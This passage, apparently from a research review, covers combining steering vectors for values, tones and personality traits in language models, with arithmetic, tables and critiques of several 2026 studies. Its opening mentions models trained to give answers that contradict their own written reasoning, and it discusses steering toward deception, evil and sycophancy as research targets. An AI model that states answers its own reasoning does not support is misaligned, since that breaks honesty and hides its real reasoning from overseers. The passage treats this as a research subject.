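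Dishonest behaviour may not be a single trait either. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training models to give final answers that contradicted their written reasoning. In one example, the reasoning favoured a female author but the answer was "male". If one trait governed honesty, this training should have made the models less honest elsewhere. It did change their behaviour on unrelated tests, such as questions about Chinese state censorship, but training on true answers changed it in the same way.

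A decisive experiment would combine the crossed design with new kinds of lie. A researcher would train a direction on lies about topics such as opening hours and exam answers, then test it on lies about the model's own actions, with every belief paired with every assertion. The researcher would then change only the belief, for instance by altering an earlier line of the prompt, and leave the replies untouched. If the direction tracks the relation between belief and assertion, the reply that scored as a lie should now score as honest, and the honest one as a lie. Both scores would rise or fall together if the direction were only a mixture of separate cues for the situation and the wording.

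## Whether value vectors can be added together

People rarely want a model to be honest and nothing else. A model that answers patients' questions should also be kind, and careful with what other patients have told it. The obvious approach is to build one vector for each value and add them all:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Combining two values can mean that a model should have both traits at once, like a friend who is honest but gentle about a bad haircut. It can also mean that one relation sits inside another, as when a model is honest about somebody else's dishonesty. If Anna broke a vase and told Ben that she never touched it, an honest account of their conversation has to include her lie. Adding the vectors for honesty and dishonesty gives the same result in either order, so the sum can't show that the narrator is honest and Anna is dishonest, rather than the reverse. The steering experiments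 below all test the easier case, in which a model should have several traits at once.

### The arithmetic of interference

Let a and b be two trait vectors of length 1, with cosine c between them. Then

length of a + b = √(2 + 2c)

(a + b) · a = (a + b) · b = 1 + c

The second line shows how far the sum moves an activation along each trait's direction. Either vector alone would move it by 1. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the cosines in the first and last rows of this table, measured between vectors for tones of voice at layer 14 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

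| Pair | Cosine | Length of the sum | Movement along each trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Any perpendicular pair | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.71 | 1.46 |

A researcher who tuned each vector alone would therefore steer too weakly towards "concise and expert" and too strongly towards "casual and empathetic". In a separate set of personality traits, Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of about −0.52 between honesty and dishonesty. Adding those two vectors at equal length would reduce the component along each to about 0.48 of its original size, and the sum would not represent an honest report of a lie.

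When two vectors partly cancel, unequal lengths make the effect worse for the shorter one. At layer 7 of the same model, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with that ratio also had a cosine of −0.45, adding both would push the model away from the shorter vector's trait, because the net movement along that vector would be 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26 times its length.

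Two value vectors can still be added if the researcher corrects for the cosine c between them. Multiplying both unit vectors by 1/(1 + c) restores a movement of 1 along each trait. For "concise and expert" the factor is 1.82, and the total push has a length of 1.91, compared with 1.41 for a perpendicular pair. Conflicting traits therefore need a larger push, and large pushes damage the text.

A more popular correction is to orthogonalise the vectors by removing the part of the second that lies along the first. The second vector becomes b − ca, and the sum now moves the activation by exactly 1 along the first trait and by 1 + c − c² along the second. With c = −0.45, the movement along the second trait is 0.35, which is less than the 0.55 from plain addition. Orthogonalising a conflicting pair therefore preserves the full movement along whichever trait comes first but reduces the movement along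 the other.

Orthogonalising value vectors can remove something the researcher wanted to keep. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends orthogonalising but reports that it does not eliminate interference. Warmth and sycophancy separated poorly in that paper, probably because some examples written to show one trait also showed the other. If the sycophancy vector contains some warmth, making the warmth vector orthogonal to it removes some warmth too.

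### Combining up to four writing styles

Replies need not follow the arithmetic of activations, so the methods have to be tried. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built mean-difference vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as sarcasm, rhyme and the style of a children's book. These are not values, but they are plentiful and easy to score. For each vector, the researchers found the best layer and strength, and then combined two vectors in four ways:

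- **Orthogonalised:** remove the overlap from the second vector, then add both at their own strengths.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer.
- **Tuned mean:** average the two vectors after multiplying each by its own strength.
- **Unit norm:** scale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared coefficient.

If the two styles worked best at different layers, the first and third methods fell back to the second method. A judge model scored style and coherence from 0 to 100. The table shows the average change in a style's score compared with steering towards that style alone.

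| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, style | Qwen2.5-7B, coherence | Llama-3.1-8B, style | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of style, and the first three also fell well below a coherence of 75, the researchers' own minimum. This is probably partly due to how the researchers tuned the vectors. They had set each one to express its style as strongly as possible while keeping coherence at 75 or above, which left little room to add a second vector without falling below that minimum.

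Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails. The styles in each set of four were supposed to be compatible, but with all four vectors, most methods produced no sign of the styles or scored below zero on a scale from −2 to 2. The change of task explains some of this loss, since many single vectors also did worse on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to build them. But scores kept falling as more vectors were added, even though the task stayed the same.

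Under unit norm, coherence surprisingly rose as the researchers added more vectors. The formula averages the vectors, which weakens the total push. If n unit vectors are perpendicular, their average has length 1/√n and moves the activation by only 1/n along each trait. With four vectors, the total push is half as strong as with one, and each trait gets a quarter of the push it would get alone. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the coefficient with the number of traits. Multiplying it by n would restore each trait's push, but the total push would then be √n times as large as for a single trait. Adding traits this way would therefore bring the model closer to the limit of disturbance it can tolerate, even if their vectors don't conflict.

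### An audit of 171 pairs

Measuring how often addition works requires testing more than a few chosen combinations. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including sycophancy, optimism, assertiveness and "evil", in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they added both vectors at layer 20, each at the highest strength used for single traits, and compared each trait's score out of 100 with its best score when steered alone.

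They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or more while the other lost over 20. In a destructive pair, both lost over 20. They also separated natural traits, which the model already showed strongly without steering, from steerable ones, which the vector had to induce.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
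|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

All 40 destructive pairs consisted of two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues describe the natural traits as anchors that keep a combination from collapsing. A simpler explanation is that the model shows a natural trait anyway, so the trait can survive even if its vector contributes nothing to the sum. None of the 51 pairs with a natural trait collapsed, but only three of the 19 traits were natural, and every one of those pairs includes at least one of the three. The finding therefore rests on less data than the number of pairs might suggest.

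Some of the 40 failures may have occurred only because two vectors at full strength disturb the model more than one does. Pairing each trait vector with a random vector of the same length would show how many, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include random controls. Whatever the cause, the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use steering to add two values that a model lacks, because only 35 of the 120 steerable pairs (29%) combined well by a fairly lenient standard.

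### How an earlier vector changes the later layers

Adding each vector at a different layer avoids summing them directly, but the first vector then changes the activations to which the second is added. Let F stand for the layers between the two points. An activation x at the first point normally becomes F(x) at the second, but adding the first vector, v₁, with strength α₁ changes the result to F(x + α₁v₁). The researcher built the second vector from unsteered activations, so it is now added to activations that differ from those used to build it.

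Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, attribute the failure of simple combinations to this shift. To correct for it, they build the vectors one after another. Each vector is the direction of a linear classifier for one of the "Big Five" personality traits. The first comes from ordinary activations. The second comes from a mixture of ordinary activations and ones already steered by the first vector at random strengths, and so on for later vectors.

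In one experiment, researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. GPT-4 scored Llama's short answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, so a higher figure usually means worse text.

| Vectors | Extraversion (aim: up) | Neuroticism (aim: up) | Agreeableness (aim: down) | Perplexity |
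|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Built separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Built in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The improvement is large, but its cause is less clear than the paper suggests. If F were linear, the first vector would shift every later activation by the same amount, so the difference between the positive and negative examples for the second trait would not change. The shift can therefore spoil the second vector only if the layers in between are nonlinear. But building the vectors in sequence also made them much closer to perpendicular, whereas the separately built vectors overlapped considerably, for instance those for extraversion and openness. The reduced overlap could explain the improvement even in a perfectly linear network. A comparison with vectors that were only orthogonalised would help to identify the cause.

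Hoppe and colleagues' result seems to give the linear representation hypothesis less support than they claim. Under the strict form of the hypothesis, the vector for neuroticism should be the same whatever other traits are active, but they had to rebuild it to allow for extraversion. A vector built third in the sequence also differs from one built first, even though both have the same name.

### Rotating instead of adding

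Ghasemi and colleagues replace the fixed sum of vectors with a method called ORBIT. It finds the small subspace that contains the directions of all the target traits and changes only the part of each activation that lies in that subspace.

1. For each trait k, measure how far the activation at the current token lies along the trait's direction b̂ₖ. If it already points towards the trait, set a gate gₖ to zero. Otherwise, set gₖ to the distance by which it points away.
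2. Add up the directions, weighted by their gates: r = Σ gₖb̂ₖ.
3. Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace until it points along r, keeping its length the same.

An optional extra push uses the same gates. The table compares ORBIT with contrastive activation addition in the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Results are averaged over combinations of five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy), and gains are in points on a ten-point scale.

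| Traits at once | Addition, average gain | Addition, weakest trait | ORBIT, average gain | ORBIT, weakest trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | – | 2.56 | – |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 2.27 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.41 | −0.14 | 1.83 | 0.24 |

ORBIT was already twice as effective as addition with one trait, when there was nothing to combine, perhaps because it acts at every layer and addition acts at only one. Its average gain also held up much better as more traits were added. But with three traits, the weakest gained only 0.24 points under ORBIT, so most of the average gain came from the other two. With three tones of voice instead of personality traits, the weakest got worse by about a point under both methods.

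The pair with a cosine of −0.45 was still difficult to combine, and ORBIT raised both scores only slightly, conciseness from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69. When Ghasemi and colleagues asked for a casual tone with less expertise, the same model moved from 1.50 to 8.19 on casualness and from 7.31 to 1.41 on expertise. Casual text usually sounds less expert anyway, so this combination required little more than one change.

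Simpler ways of combining rotations did badly. Rotating for empathy and sycophancy one after the other left sycophancy at about its unsteered level in either order. Empathy rose from 6.75 to 7.31 when its rotation came last and stayed at 6.75 when it came first. ORBIT's single rotation raised both traits, empathy to 8.75 and sycophancy to 3.44. Its gates depend on the activation at each token, so this result doesn't show that fixed vectors can be added together. It better fits the third view, that the right change depends on the input.

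### When the values themselves conflict

Some interference arises because the traits themselves conflict. The "concise" vector came from instructions to use minimal words and avoid elaboration, and the "expert" vector came from instructions to use technical vocabulary and cite research. No method could fully satisfy both sets of instructions. Power and universalism conflict in much the same way in Schwartz's theory, so vectors that preserve his circle of values should interfere when the values are opposed. A power vector that left universalism unchanged would be evidence against a match between the vectors and the circle.

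Prompting can show how much values conflict when there are no vectors to cancel each other out. *VALUEFLOW* prompted ten models, telling each that it was a person who, for instance, strongly valued one thing and weakly rejected another. A judge model then scored the reply from −10 to 10 on each value. All of the paper's results for several values at once come from prompts like these.

Similar values combined roughly additively. When the researchers prompted for more of one than the other, the scores shifted accordingly. Opposed values traded off, and one usually dominated. The researchers also set five values at once, one strongly positive, two weakly positive, one weakly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive value largely decided the outcome, and the negative instructions mostly weakened a value without reversing it. A model told to embrace universalism and firmly reject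 benevolence ended up close to neutral on benevolence. Zeng and colleagues saw one trait dominate another in 67 pairs of vectors, and here the same thing happened without any steering vectors.

*VALUEFLOW* also tried to produce a value by asking only for its parts. "Face" here means protecting one's public image.

| Target and its parts | Embrace: parts | Embrace: target | Reject: parts | Reject: target |
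|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring, dependability | 6.7 | 6.5 | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| Conformity: rules, interpersonal | 7.5 | 7.1 | −1.7 | 4.7 |
| Face: power, security | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Humility: conformity, benevolence | 5.9 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Prompting with the parts of a value worked about as well as prompting with the whole value when the model was asked to embrace it. For conformity, the parts worked much better when the model was asked to reject the value, because the direct instruction to reject conformity left the models scoring 4.7 in favour of it. This still amounts to having two traits at once, since caring and dependability are both parts of benevolence.

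Whether the same holds for vectors is an open question. The researchers tried mean-difference vectors for single values in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the vectors shifted some values but gave limited control overall. An easy first check would be to add the vectors for caring and dependability and measure the cosine between the sum and a separately built benevolence vector.

### Successful addition and what it can prove

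Plain addition sometimes works. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, point out that earlier studies disagreed. Teun van der Weij and colleagues found in 2024 that summing several vectors into one mostly failed, while Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues combined two instructions by adding their vectors at separate layers. Kang and colleagues suspected that the choice of layers and strengths explained the disagreement. In four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, they added a vector for the language of the reply in an early layer and one for conciseness in a middle layer.

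The combination worked for many languages, most reliably in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and least reliably in the smallest Llama. On average, it did worse than asking for a short answer in the target language. When asked in English how vaccines protect people and what herd immunity is, the steered Llama produced a short reply in ungrammatical German, saying that without infection there is no illness and no pain. The paper lists this reply as a success, although it never mentions herd immunity.

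Kang and colleagues found that the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, and suggest that this is why the vectors can be added. They attribute the uneven results to a slight overlap in later layers, which was greater for languages whose text splits into more tokens. That overlap may reflect text length more than any shared behaviour. Near-perpendicularity is a plausible explanation for this pair, but Mittal and colleagues' vectors for workplace values were also nearly perpendicular in two models and still failed to raise the intended value.

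Successful addition mainly shows that two directions do not interfere with each other. Language and length are properties of a text, and neither depends on relations between people. If one vector encoded only German vocabulary and the other only a tendency to stop early, they would add just as well, so the sceptical view also predicts this success. Failure is equally hard to interpret, because two vectors that captured honesty and kindness perfectly could still partly cancel, or push the activation too far when added at full strength.

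It would be more informative to ask whether a combination contains anything that its parts lack. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) takes this approach to personality. It extracts a direction for each joint target directly, and then measures how much of it the single-trait directions explain. For honesty and kindness, one would write

v(honest and kind) = αv(honest) + βv(kind) + r

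and examine the remainder r. People who are both honest and kind choose which truth to tell first and soften it without making it false. That skill may belong to neither trait alone, and if the model represents it, r should contain some of it. A large remainder could also be noise or a difference in format, so r would have to improve replies to new questions before it counted as evidence.

The nearest evidence on relations inside relations comes from function vectors. Todd and colleagues' sum for "the capital of the last country in the list" applies one relation to the result of another, though the same method mostly failed for translation. Even when the sum works, the model performs both steps itself. If the model is to report Anna's lie honestly, a sum of the honesty and dishonesty vectors added at every token cannot specify that Anna is dishonest and the model is honest. Qin and colleagues'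 role-swap vector suggests that adding the vectors at different tokens could. For instance, one could add the dishonesty vector at Anna's name and the honesty vector only where the model writes its own account.
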